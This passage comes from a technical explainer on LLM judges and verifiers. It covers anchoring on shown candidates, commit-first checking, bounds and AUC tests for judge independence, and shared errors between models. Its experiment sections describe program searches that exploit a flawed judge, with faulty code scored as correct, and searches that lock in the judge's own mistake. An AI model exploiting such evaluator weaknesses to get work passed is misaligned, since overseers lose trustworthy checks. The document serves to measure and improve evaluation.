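Committing first closed about 40% of the gap for the 8B judge. The 1.7B judge got slightly worse, probably because it was comparing programs with its own solutions, most of which were wrong, as Zhou reports. Committing to a full program gave much the same results as committing to a sketch, so the sketch's vagueness doesn't seem to have limited the gain.

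A judge can shrink the gap by rejecting more programs of every kind, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that it chose better ones. In Zhou's data, Llama-3.1-8B with a strictly worded prompt accepted no wrong programs but only 10% of the right ones. With a more balanced prompt, it accepted 92% of the wrong programs and 97% of the right ones. The wording changed how readily Llama accepted programs, but it could still barely tell right ones from wrong ones, with a discrimination of 0.10 at best. On GSM8K, committing to its own answer first raised the same model's discrimination from 0.08 to 0.91.

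Solving first may also be unnecessary when the verifier is much stronger than the model it checks. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, such a verifier could choose among a weaker model's solutions without solving the problems itself.

### How much of the difference comes from the order

Committing first probably explains only part of the gap between 72% and 1% on GSM8K. Zhou describes the recompute and commit-first conditions as "differing only in whether it commits first", but details of the set-up suggest other differences.

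Under the ordinary grading prompt, the judge had to return only a data object with three fields: a score for the answer, a score for the reasoning, and an explanation. Zhou capped this reply at 256 tokens. A language model writes from left to right, so a judge that filled in the fields in the order listed gave both scores before writing any working. The recompute condition added an instruction to solve the problem before scoring, but if the reply format stayed the same, the judge had no place to write out a solution first.

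The commit-first judge very likely wrote out its reasoning before committing to an answer. Its committed answers were right 97% of the time, yet Qwen3-4B answered only about one in five GSM8K questions correctly with its step-by-step reasoning suppressed. It can't have got the answers from the candidates, which were mostly wrong. If it did reason first, it not only worked in a different order from the judge it outperformed but also reasoned much more. For the Gemma runs, Zhou states that the judge that read the candidate had 256 tokens, while the blind solver had 2,048 and its reasoning mode switched on.

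Reasoning can make a small model a much better judge. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models on choosing the better of two responses, with the reasoning mode off and with it on. The models saw both responses and got the same prompt in each case. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a standard test for judges, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to 96% and Qwen3-1.7B's from 66% to 87%. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar paired comparisons on three benchmarks, where reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes hurt, in some cases because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

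A judge that reads the candidate but has 2,000 tokens for reasoning would therefore probably accept far fewer than 72% of wrong GSM8K answers. It is hard to say how many fewer, because choosing the better of two responses is a different task from deciding whether one response is right.

Lack of room to reason doesn't explain everything, though. GPT-4 had space to solve the inequality question and still copied the wrong count. In Zhou's code experiment, the judging step had a budget of 12,288 tokens, and committing first still reduced the 8B judge's gap. However, the commit-first judge also had up to 24,576 tokens for its own solution, so this comparison wasn't equal either. The gain on code was much smaller than on GSM8K. Part of the GSM8K gain may have come from giving the ordinary judge too little room to reason, but code is also harder and doesn't allow exact matching, which could also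 explain the difference.

The matching rule also held the commit-first judge to the answer it had written, while the recompute judge could still accept any answer. Zhou's figures therefore combine the benefit of writing an answer down with the benefit of taking the decision away from the judge.

The sample is also small. On 128 questions, a false-positive rate of 1.2% means the verifier accepted one of about 80 wrong answers, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6% or 7%. That is still far below 72%, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that leaving the candidate in view is as safe as removing it. The blind-solving results, which cover 1,319 questions, are much more reliable.

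The choice of task also favors solving first. The verifier can solve 93% of the problems, but only about 20% of the answers it checks are right. In practice, someone who had both sets of answers would use the verifier's. A more typical case would pair a good solver with a verifier of similar strength, and the verifier's own mistakes would matter more there.

### What a fairer comparison would hold fixed

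A fairer test would use the same model, candidates and token budget, require written reasoning before any verdict, and change one thing at a time. It would start with a verifier that sees the candidate, reasons at length, and then accepts or rejects it. The first change would be to make the verifier record its own answer as it reasons but still use its judgment for the verdict, which would show the effect of recording an answer. The second would be to have a program accept the candidate only if it matches that answer, which would show the effect of the matching rule. The third would be to remove the candidate from the verifier's prompt, which would show how much it had been affecting the verifier's solution.

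Only the last of these steps isolates anchoring. If seeing a candidate shifts the verifier's own answer toward it, a matching rule can't correct the bias, because the candidate will match the biased answer. The earlier steps would show whether a developer could get most of the benefit with fewer resources, for example by giving the judge more room to reason.

Such a test would also need to report how many right answers the verifier rejects, not just how many wrong ones it accepts. Blind solving looks very good on GSM8K partly because the verifier rarely gets a problem wrong when the candidate answer is right. On harder problems, the same rule would reject a right answer whenever the verifier made a mistake.

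### What evaluation software does by default

Most developers base their judging prompts on a template from an evaluation framework, a software package for testing AI systems. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), Gozel examined the default templates and documented examples in eight widely used frameworks: DeepEval, Ragas, Promptfoo, OpenAI Evals, Braintrust autoevals, LangChain, Arize Phoenix and MLflow.

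Gozel found 27 judge configurations. Three were for subjective tasks, which have no definite answer to commit to. None of the other 24 used commit-first checking; they all sent the question, the candidate answer and any reference answer to the judge in one call and took its overall verdict.

Nine of the 24 configurations told the judge to work through the problem step by step when it could already see the candidate answer. All nine derive from one earlier prompt, which Gozel traced through a spelling mistake that developers had copied along with the text. Thirteen configurations gave the judge a reference answer, which can help, but the judge still has to decide whether the candidate answer agrees with it.

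Gozel calls the step-by-step version ineffective, citing Zhou's 72%. That figure may not carry over to these nine templates, because they include an instruction to write out reasoning and Zhou's judge had very little space to do so. A similar instruction cut GPT-4's failures from 14 to 6 in the 2023 test. The templates probably don't prevent anchoring, but nobody has shown that judges using them accept 72% of wrong answers. Gozel also says Zhou's commit-first judge saw the question alone before seeing the candidate, but in the condition that gave 1.2%, the candidate was in the prompt from the start.

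The census covers default settings, which teams often change, and records particular software versions. Gozel rechecked all the packages on the day of submission and found that one had changed, without affecting the result. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so has an interest in finding flaws in them. However, the census is easy to check because each entry gives its source file and version.

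Some judging prompts outside these frameworks come closer to making the verifier solve first. According to *JudgeBench* (2024), the prompt for Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat models, tells the judge to write its own answer before analyzing the two responses. The judge still decides the final verdict, so it can abandon its own answer.

### A commit-first procedure

The experiments suggest a simple check in which the verifier solves the problem without seeing the candidate answer, then compares the two answers in a separate step. This method combines blind solving with commit-first checking.

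1. **Choose suitable questions.** The answer should be something a program can compare, such as a number, a date or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Try the verifier on a sample of questions with known answers to make sure it can usually solve them. On a programming task that the judge itself got wrong, Gozel found that committing first let more faulty programs through.
2. **Send the question alone.** Include everything the original solver had, such as documents or data, but nothing that the solver wrote. Allow enough tokens for a full solution.
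3. **Ask for a fixed last line.** "My answer:" followed by the answer is enough. Ask for the working before this line, since an answer written first can't benefit from reasoning that comes after it.
4. **Save the answer before bringing in the candidate.** If the line is missing or the reply was cut off, run the step again with more room. If it fails again, record that there was no verdict. Zhou's code experiment counted such cases as rejections, which is safe against wrong answers but also discards right ones.
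5. **Compare the two answers with a program.** Put them in the same form first, so that "$280", "280.00" and "280 dollars" all match.
6. **Accept only a match.** A mismatch means that at least one of the answers is wrong, and it doesn't show which. Depending on the stakes, reject the candidate or send the question to a person or a stronger model. Asking the same verifier to reconsider with the candidate in view would expose its verdict to anchoring again.

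For the bookshop question, GPT-4 would receive only the list of books and prices. It would record 280, as it did when Zheng and colleagues asked it separately, and the program would reject both 115 and 295.

If the system allows only one call, the candidate has to stay in the prompt. The developer can still require the verifier to write its working and the "My answer" line before any comparison, and have a program read only that line. This keeps the matching rule, but the verifier will have read the candidate before solving. The developer can test whether this changes the verifier's answers by running a sample of questions with and without the candidate.

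## Testing a verifier for anchoring

Anyone with a set of questions, their correct answers and wrong candidate answers can test a verifier for anchoring. The test compares the share of wrong candidates the verifier accepts with the largest share it could accept if the candidates did not influence its judgment. Zhou derived this limit, which depends only on how often the verifier can answer the questions correctly without seeing a candidate.

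### The limit for an independent verifier

A verifier that works independently and accepts only exact matches can pass a wrong candidate only by making the same error. It can therefore do so only on problems it gets wrong, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − solve accuracy.

Both figures refer to the problems whose candidates are wrong. The verifier reaches the limit only if all its errors are identical to the candidate's. Blind solving in Zhou's GSM8K experiment stayed far below that limit.

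The excess over the limit is

D = false-positive rate − (1 − solve accuracy).

Zhou's judge failed to solve 7% of the problems alone and accepted 71.9% of wrong answers under the recompute prompt, so D is 0.719 − 0.07, or 0.649.

Zhou also converts D into an amount of information. Imagine listing the probability of every answer the verifier might give to a problem, first when it works alone and then when it has seen the candidate. If it gives the candidate's wrong answer at most 7% of the time in the first case and 71.9% in the second, the two lists differ by at least 0.649 on that answer. Statisticians call the largest difference between two such lists, over any answer or group of answers, the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, relates it to another measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is always at least twice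 the square of the distance. Since the average of a set of squares is never less than the square of their average, the same holds for averages over many problems. The divergence here is therefore at least

2D² = 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats.

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits, so this is about 1.2 bits, slightly more than the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds gives.

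Zhou describes the result as information that the verifier's answer shares with the candidate. Strictly, calculating that would require the verifier's accuracy when it sees various candidates, but the 93% is its accuracy without seeing one. The 0.84 nats is better understood as a minimum for how far seeing the candidate moves the verifier's answers. This minimum shrinks quickly as D falls (an excess of 0.1 implies only 0.02 nats), so D is easier to use.

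A positive D shows that the verifier is not independent, not strict about matching, or both, but it doesn't show which. Zhou's recompute judge gave a score but recorded no answer of its own, and the calculation treats each acceptance as if the judge had given the candidate's answer. A judge that replied "correct" every time without reading the candidate would have an excess of 0.93 and no anchoring. Zhou's claim that the excess certifies the judge as anchored is therefore too strong. Distinguishing anchoring from a habit of accepting requires one more measurement, described below.

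### Measuring solve accuracy on the right problems

Problems with wrong candidates tend to be harder than average, both for the model that proposed the answers and for the verifier. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions, of which the verifier solves 98%, and 100 hard ones, of which it solves 60%. Its overall solve accuracy is 79%, which suggests a limit of 21% on its false-positive rate. But if 10 of the easy questions and 70 of the hard ones have wrong candidates, the verifier solves only about 65% of those 80, and the correct limit is 35%. A false-positive rate of 30% would exceed the 21% limit but not the correct one.

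Zhou's proof defines solve accuracy over only the problems with wrong candidates, but the 93% appears to cover all the problems. Correcting for this changes little. Blind solving accepted 97% of the right candidates, so the judge solved 97% of the problems those candidates came from. Those problems made up about a fifth of the total, so the judge must have solved about 92% of the rest for the overall figure to be 93%. Using 92% raises the limit from 7% to 8% and lowers D to about 0.64.

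A smaller excess needs more care. The table below shows invented results for 100 wrong candidates, each from a different problem. The verifier solved 85 of the problems alone and accepted 40 of the candidates.

| | Accepts the wrong candidate | Rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem alone | 30 | 55 | 85 |
| Failed to solve it alone | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| All | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The limit is 15%, so D is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25, and 2D² is 0.125 nats. The sampling error can be found by scoring each problem 1 if the verifier accepted the candidate and 0 if it did not, then subtracting 1 if the verifier failed to solve the problem alone. Thirty problems score +1, five score −1 and the other 65 score 0. The mean is D, 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.54. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 100 gives a standard error of 0.054, so the 95% confidence interval runs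 from about 0.14 to 0.36. The interval excludes zero, so the excess is real, but its size is uncertain. With the same number of candidates, an excess of 0.05 could easily be chance.

This calculation pairs the two results for each problem, a method that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for comparing models. It also assumes that the problems are independent. If the 100 candidates were four answers to each of 25 questions, the sample would contain less information than 100 independent problems, and the standard error would have to be clustered by question. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones.

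The verifier's solo answers also allow a tighter comparison. Suppose its wrong answer matched the candidate's on 6 of the 15 problems it failed to solve. An independent verifier that accepted only matches would have accepted 6 candidates, not 15, so the 40 observed acceptances are 34 more than independence would produce. Counting matches matters most on hard problems, where the limit is too loose to be useful. A verifier that solves 40% of the problems could accept 60% of the wrong answers without exceeding it.

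### The judge as a hidden solver

The limit covers only wrong candidates. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the same reasoning to predict how well a judge can separate right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the AUC is 0.5 plus half its discrimination.

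Chen and colleagues treat the judge as a hidden solver. It forms an answer of its own, independently of the candidate, and is right with probability *c*, its competence. There are *k* possible answers, and when the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the *k* − 1 wrong ones. It accepts the candidate if the two answers match. It therefore accepts right candidates at a rate of *c*, and wrong ones at a rate of (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1), because it has to be wrong and also land on the same wrong answer. The result is

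AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1)).

On a four-option question, a judge with a competence *c* of 0.7 accepts 70% of right candidates and 10% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.80. If its competence is 0.25, no better than guessing, it accepts 25% of both and its AUC is 0.50. With *k* options, the judge can't separate right from wrong unless *c* is greater than 1/*k*. When there is no fixed list of options, two wrong answers rarely match, and the AUC approaches (1 + *c*)/2, or 0.85 for a competence of 0.7.

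Real judges don't spread their errors evenly. If *s* is the probability that the judge's own answer matches a wrong candidate, then

AUC = (1 + c − s) / 2.

In a comparison of 71 models on four-option exam questions, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance would give one in three. For a judge with a competence of 0.7, this would raise *s* from 0.10 to 0.18 and lower the AUC from 0.80 to 0.76. For one with a competence of 0.35, *s* would be 0.39 and the AUC 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, even though the judge solves more questions than a guesser would. Competence above 1/*k* is therefore necessary for a useful judge but doesn't guarantee one. (The true penalty is probably larger, since two models also tend to fail on the same questions.)

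Using a judge from another model family may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that each judged the same true and false claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

pq + r × √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)].

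With both error rates at 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.2% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, respectively, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The measured shared errors fell even less, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and rose slightly with another type of classifier. Lower error rates shrink both terms of the formula, so a more accurate judge can be a better choice than a less similar one.

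Chen and colleagues' formula assumes no anchoring, meaning that the judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate. Anchoring would increase *s*, just as shared errors do. An AUC below the prediction could come from anchoring, shared errors, or random noise in the scores, so it can't establish anchoring by itself.

### Why easy questions make a judge look better

A judge can have a high AUC without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Most right answers come from easy questions and most wrong answers from hard ones, so a judge that recognizes easy questions and gives every answer to them a high score will do better than chance.

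*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten get a score of 1. Only one answer to the second is right, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUC across all 20 answers is 0.9, even though the score depends only on the question. Within each question, the AUC is 0.5 because all the answers tie.

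Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for this effect. If *λ* is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same question, then

overall AUC = λ × (AUC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between questions).

In the two-question example, there are 10 right answers and 10 wrong ones, which make 100 pairs. Eighteen pairs come from the same question and contribute 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09. In 81 of the other 82, the right answer has the higher score, which contributes 0.81. Pairs within questions make up a smaller share in larger tests. With 100 questions and ten answers to each, half of them right, they are 1% of all pairs.

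The remedy is to compare right and wrong candidates only when they answer the same question. Difficulty is then equal for both, so a judge that responds only to difficulty has an AUC of exactly 0.5. Bulut, for example, reconstructed a published method that uses a model's internal activity in the first few tokens of its reasoning to predict whether it will reach the right answer. At four tokens, the AUC was 0.849 when all problems were pooled and 0.496 when comparisons were limited to the same problem.

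The correction can also be small. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a verifier for software fixes had an AUC of 0.79 overall and 0.75 within tasks, so most of its apparent ability was real.

### What Chen and colleagues measured

Chen and colleagues tested their model on a system that improves an AI agent by rewriting its written instructions. A gate keeps each new version only if it scores better against known answers. To find out whether a judge without those answers could replace the gate, they had Claude Sonnet score the agent's answers during real runs. These scores did not affect which versions were kept. They measured the judge's competence separately by having it solve the questions.

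| Task | Possible answers | Judge's solve accuracy | Predicted AUC | AUC, all pairs | AUC, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | 5 | 27% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions | Open | 57% | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 4 | 63% | 0.75 | 0.74 | not available |

In mathematics, the judge solved few more questions than a guesser would, and its scores were no better than chance. On factual questions, it appeared to beat the prediction until the researchers compared answers to the same question, which lowered the AUC by 0.12. They couldn't make this comparison on GPQA because the agent answered each question only once.

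These results fit the model but aren't a very strong test of it, because Chen and colleagues treat the prediction as an upper bound, and a very poor judge would also stay below it. With Claude Haiku as the judge on GPQA, the AUC was 0.79, above the bound of 0.69. Chen and colleagues suggest that difficulty inflated the measurement, or that the agent's reasoning helped Haiku judge questions it couldn't solve alone. If the second explanation is right, seeing the candidate helped the weaker judge.

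Four judges from other companies' model families showed a similar pattern. In mathematics, they solved 8–21% of the questions and had AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57. On factual questions, they solved 33–80% and had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.80. Two of them exceeded the predicted bound on factual questions by about 0.08 and 0.10, but these AUCs compare answers across different questions, which Chen and colleagues had found inflates AUCs on this task by at least 0.12. On GPQA, two judges solved 37% and 42% of the questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but their AUCs of 0.48 and 0.47 were no better than chance.

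How a tester counts unfinished answers can greatly change the measured accuracy. Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA was 84% on the questions it finished and 63% when Chen and colleagues counted the unfinished ones as failures. Reasoning models tend to run out of tokens on the questions that are hardest for them, so leaving out unfinished answers makes the judge look more competent than it is.

In a small follow-up study, Chen and colleagues used judges to control the gate. A judge passed their screen if the confidence interval for its same-question AUC lay entirely above 0.5. They compared gates controlled by judges that passed and judges that failed with a gate that used the known answers and one that decided at random.

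| Task | Gate | Same-question AUC | Final score | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Known answers | – | 0.908 | 0% | 0% |
| Factual | Judge that passed | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0% | 44% |
| Factual | Judge that failed | 0.620 | 0.842 | 33% | 33% |
| Factual | Random | – | 0.875 | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Known answers | – | 0.363 | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed | 0.425 | 0.238 | 50% | 50% |
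| Mathematics | Random | – | 0.350 | 25% | 25% |

The judge that passed the screen never accepted a harmful change, but it rejected many useful ones, and the final score was no better than with the random gate. In mathematics, the judge that failed left the agent worse off than random decisions did. The study had only three runs per gate on factual questions and two in mathematics, but it suggests that the screen can identify judges likely to let harmful changes through. It gives no reason to expect a judge that passes to improve the agent.

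### Running the test

The procedure below tests shown-candidate checking on questions with one correct answer.

1. Collect questions with known answers, similar to those the verifier will face in use. Have the model whose work it will check answer each question several times. At least 100 wrong answers, from as many different questions as possible, will measure D to within about 0.1. Keep the right answers too.
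2. Have the verifier solve each question without seeing any candidate. Use the same model and settings as for checking, with as much room to reason, and save the answers. Repeat this a few times, because a single success may be luck. Count an unfinished answer as a failure. (Gozel uses a similar check before deployment.)
3. Have the verifier check every candidate with the prompt it will use in practice. Run each check as a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence it. Record the false-positive and true-positive rates.
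4. Divide the wrong candidates according to whether the verifier solved the question alone every time, sometimes or never. Acceptances in the first group are the clearest warning, because an independent verifier that accepted only matches would make almost none.
5. Calculate the solve accuracy for the wrong candidates. A question with three wrong candidates counts three times. Subtract the limit from the false-positive rate to get D, and calculate its confidence interval. Then count how often the verifier's solo answers match the wrong candidates. Finally, calculate the AUC within questions that have both right and wrong candidates.

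If D is clearly above zero, the verifier is accepting answers that an independent solver would reject. Having the verifier solve the problem before it sees the proposed answer, and having a program compare the two answers, should remove most of these acceptances. If the confidence interval for D includes zero, the sample may be too small or the limit too loose, and the match count is a better guide.

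A false-positive rate close to the match count gives no sign of anchoring. The wrong answers that pass are mostly ones the verifier would give on its own, so hiding the candidate won't help much, and the check needs a stronger verifier or a trusted reference answer. If the rate is below the match count and the verifier still accepts most right answers, this suggests that reading the candidate's work helps it avoid errors it would make alone. A verifier that also rejects many right answers may simply be strict. A same-question AUC close to 0.5 means that the verifier can't tell good answers from bad ones to the same question, whatever its error rates. Lin and colleagues found that being able to solve a question doesn't ensure that a model judges answers to it well.

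An extra run can separate anchoring from a habit of accepting. In this run, the verifier sees the candidate but must write its own answer before giving a verdict. In the invented example, the verifier's solo answers matched 6 of the 100 wrong candidates. Suppose 22 match when it can see the candidates, and it still accepts 40. The 16 additional matches are due to anchoring, because seeing the candidate changed the verifier's own answer. At least 18 of the acceptances contradict the answer the verifier just wrote, which suggests leniency or a failure to compare. Accepting only candidates that match the verifier's answer would prevent those 18, but only hiding the candidate would prevent the 16 anchored matches. The extra run helps diagnose the errors but doesn't measure the bias under the original prompt, since writing an answer first may itself reduce that bias.

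### Where the test does not work

The test needs answers that a program can match, so it does not apply to essays or advice, where two good answers may have little in common. Some precise questions also have many correct answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of asking for a graph with a certain property. A list of reference answers would have to include every such graph, but a judge can check directly whether a proposed graph has the property.

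It is also a poor guide when checking is much easier than solving. A model may struggle to find the prime factors of 8,051, but if the candidate is 83 × 97, it only has to multiply them. Its low solve accuracy would set a high limit, so a false-positive rate below that limit would be weak evidence of independence. Chen and colleagues exclude such tasks from their model because a judge that can't solve a problem may still be able to check a solution. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult open-ended mathematics, three models judged the steps of their own solutions. They consistently judged a higher share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving. Accepting every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models were catching some of their own errors.

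Without known answers, a developer can still look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The same method works for a verifier if a question has only one correct answer. The developer shows the verifier two different candidates in separate calls, and if it accepts both, at least one acceptance is an error. This gives only a minimum number of errors, because a verifier that accepts the wrong candidate and rejects the right one doesn't contradict itself.

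## When the verifier's own answer is wrong

When a verifier solves the problem first and gets it wrong, the matching rule makes it reject every correct candidate and accept any candidate with the same wrong answer. This is the main objection to commit-first checking and blind solving. The failure is also hard to notice, because a match on a wrong answer looks the same as a match on a right one.

Zhou's 1.7B judge did slightly worse after committing to its own mostly wrong programs. Gozel's experiments show a more serious case, in which a search for good programs settled on the judge's own error.

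### A search that settled on the judge's mistake

Gozel had Claude Sonnet 5 write solutions to four small Python tasks. Each run produced 96 programs in 12 rounds of eight, and the two best-scoring programs from each round became the starting point for the next. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which used the DeepEval framework's G-Eval template as DeepEval's documentation recommends.

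A second set of tests, hidden from the search, checked whether the programs worked. Gozel counted a program as a failure of the scoring system if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. A program that passed every visible test needed only 0.6 from the judge to reach that score. Gozel then repeated the runs with a commit-first judge, which solved each task once at the start and compared every program with that solution.

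| Task | Judge | Wrong programs scored as good (of 96, two runs) | Hidden-test score in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval merging | Ordinary | 90 and 93 | 0.667 in both runs |
| Interval merging | Commit-first | 0 and 0 | 1.0 in both runs |
| Duration parsing | Ordinary | 37 and 41 | 1.0 in both runs |
| Duration parsing | Commit-first | 50 and 75 | 0.958 in one run, 0.667 in the other |

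The interval task was to join ranges of numbers that overlap or touch, so that (1, 2) and (2, 3) become (1, 3). The winning program also joined (1, 2) and (3, 4), which do not touch. None of the visible tests covered such a case. The ordinary judge found the faulty line, described what it did, and gave the program full marks for it. The problem did not occur with the commit-first judge, which had a correct solution to compare against.

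The duration task was to read lengths of time written as text. The judge's own solution scored 0.667 on the hidden tests because it accepted badly formed text that it should have rejected. In one of the two commit-first runs, the final programs got exactly the same score on those tests, while the evaluator gave them an average of 0.99. The search had found programs that matched the judge's solution, including its mistake. The other run mostly recovered, so committing first can lock in a judge's error but doesn't always.

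The remaining two tasks showed no effect under either method because Sonnet solved them correctly from the first round.

### Checking the judge for a few pence

Gozel also asked each judge to solve every task three times and ran the solutions through the hidden tests. This cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Neither judge ever solved the duration task, which fits with commit-first checking failing there. Haiku solved interval merging in all three attempts, but Opus solved it in only one.

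That difference also fits how the two models did as ordinary judges. When Haiku judged the interval task, only 4 of 96 programs were wrong but scored as good, compared with 90 and 93 when Opus judged. How well a model judges depends on how well it solves the particular task, so a larger or more expensive model is not always the better judge.

The probe is less reassuring about Opus on interval merging, where committing first worked perfectly. If Opus solves that task only one time in three, it had about a one in nine chance of committing to a correct solution in both runs. Three attempts are too few to estimate the rate well, but the two successful runs may have been partly luck. A developer who has the model commit to a single solution and reuses it for a whole search is relying heavily on that one attempt being correct.

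The experiment also covers only four short tasks, one generator and judges from one company, and the Haiku results come from single runs. A rule that Gozel had set in advance for choosing tasks would have excluded all four, three of them because their hidden tests were too coarse. Two of the hidden tests checked for behavior that the task descriptions never required, although leaving them out changed none of the counts above. Gozel's declared commercial interest is also relevant, because the probe is the kind of service the new company might sell. The stored programs and tests are public, so others can check the counts.

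### Giving the judge its own answer as a reference

Lin and colleagues tested a less strict version of solving first on far more questions. They had each of 11 judges answer a question alone, then gave the judge that answer as a reference, alongside the candidate answer. They also told the judge to solve the problem again and compare its new result with both answers. The judge did not have to base its verdict on whether the candidate matched the reference, so it could overrule its earlier answer.

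This made the judges' verdicts depend much more on whether they could solve the question. The partial correlation between solving and judging, described earlier, rose by about 0.35 on average. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU Pro, it rose from 0.28 to 0.57. The increase is unsurprising, since a judge that relies on its own answer will be right or wrong along with it. The higher correlation makes solve accuracy a better guide for choosing a judge, but it doesn't mean that the judges became more accurate.

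Judges became more accurate on questions they had answered correctly themselves. On those questions in MMLU Pro, their accuracy in judging wrong candidate answers rose from 46–75% to 78–97%. Their verdicts got worse when their own answer was wrong, because they were now comparing correct candidate answers with a wrong reference.

Which of these two effects is larger depends on how often the judge's own answer is right. On MMLU Pro, self-reference beat ordinary judging only for judges that solved more than about 50% of the questions. Lin and colleagues warn that this threshold will differ on other datasets.

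A simplified case suggests one reason. Lin and colleagues scored their judges by F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) with the true-positive rate. Suppose a judge accepts only answers that match its own, and it never makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the candidates. Its precision is then 1 and its true-positive rate equals its solve accuracy *v*, so its F1 is 2*v*/(1 + *v*). A judge that accepts everything has a true-positive rate of 1 and a precision equal to the writing model's accuracy *a*, so its F1 is 2*a*/(1 + *a*). Matching therefore gives a higher F1 only if *v* is greater than *a*. Real judges do better than accepting everything, and real models share errors, so the actual threshold could be higher. A judge may therefore solve problems accurately enough to check a weak model but not a strong one.

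### What a match and a mismatch are worth

Suppose the author and the verifier are each right on 80% of questions, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions. The matching rule accepts exactly those answers, so everything it accepts is correct.

The verifier rejects the other 36%. In 16 of those 36 cases the author was right and the verifier was wrong, so 44% of the rejected answers were correct.

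The table below compares this case with two others. In the middle column, both models are still right 80% of the time, but they tend to fail on the same questions. They are both wrong on 10 questions in 100, compared with 4 if their errors were independent, and they give the same wrong answer on 6 of those 10. That matches the 60% rate Kim and colleagues found on four-option questions. In the last column, the author is right 95% of the time and the verifier 60%, again with no shared errors.

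| Per 100 questions | Both 80%, no shared errors | Both 80%, shared errors | Author 95%, verifier 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, both right | 64 | 70 | 57 |
| Accepted, both wrong in the same way | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Rejected, only the author right | 16 | 10 | 38 |
| Rejected, only the verifier right | 16 | 10 | 3 |
| Rejected, both wrong in different ways | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **Share of accepted answers that are right** | 100% | 92% | 100% |
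| **Share of rejected answers that are right** | 44% | 42% | 88% |

Shared errors raise the agreement rate but make the check less reliable. The models agree on 76 questions instead of 64, and 6 of the accepted answers are now wrong, a false-positive rate of 30% (6 of the author's 20 errors). A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that the check is working.

With the strong author and weak verifier, automatic rejection is usually a mistake, because it discards 38 right answers to remove 5 wrong ones. Replacing the candidate with the verifier's answer would be worse, since it would lower the system's accuracy from 95% to 60%. The 88% figure doesn't depend much on the assumption that the two models' errors are independent. The candidate is right after at least 87.5% of mismatches no matter how the errors overlap.

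The general rule is simple when there are no shared errors. A wrong candidate always produces a mismatch, and a right one produces a mismatch only when the verifier fails. After a mismatch, the odds that the candidate is right are therefore

a / (1 − a) × (1 − v).

The odds that the strong author's answer is right start at 19 to 1, and a mismatch with a verifier that is right 60% of the time reduces them to 7.6 to 1. When both models are right 80% of the time, the odds start at 4 to 1 and fall to 0.8 to 1. Rejecting the strong author's answer after a mismatch is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 7.6 times as much harm as discarding a right one. That may be true of a drug dose, but not of most homework questions.

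As in the test for anchoring, both accuracies have to come from questions like the ones in dispute, which tend to be the hardest.

The same verifier can thus be useful or harmful depending on how the system uses its verdict. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) argues more generally that the harm an AI judge does comes partly from its scores and partly from how much the decision rule relies on them.

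### Wrongful rejections during training

Wrongly rejecting an answer does little harm if the system draws another one, but in training the harm can spread to questions the verifier never saw. Yue and Vance (2026, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*) trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

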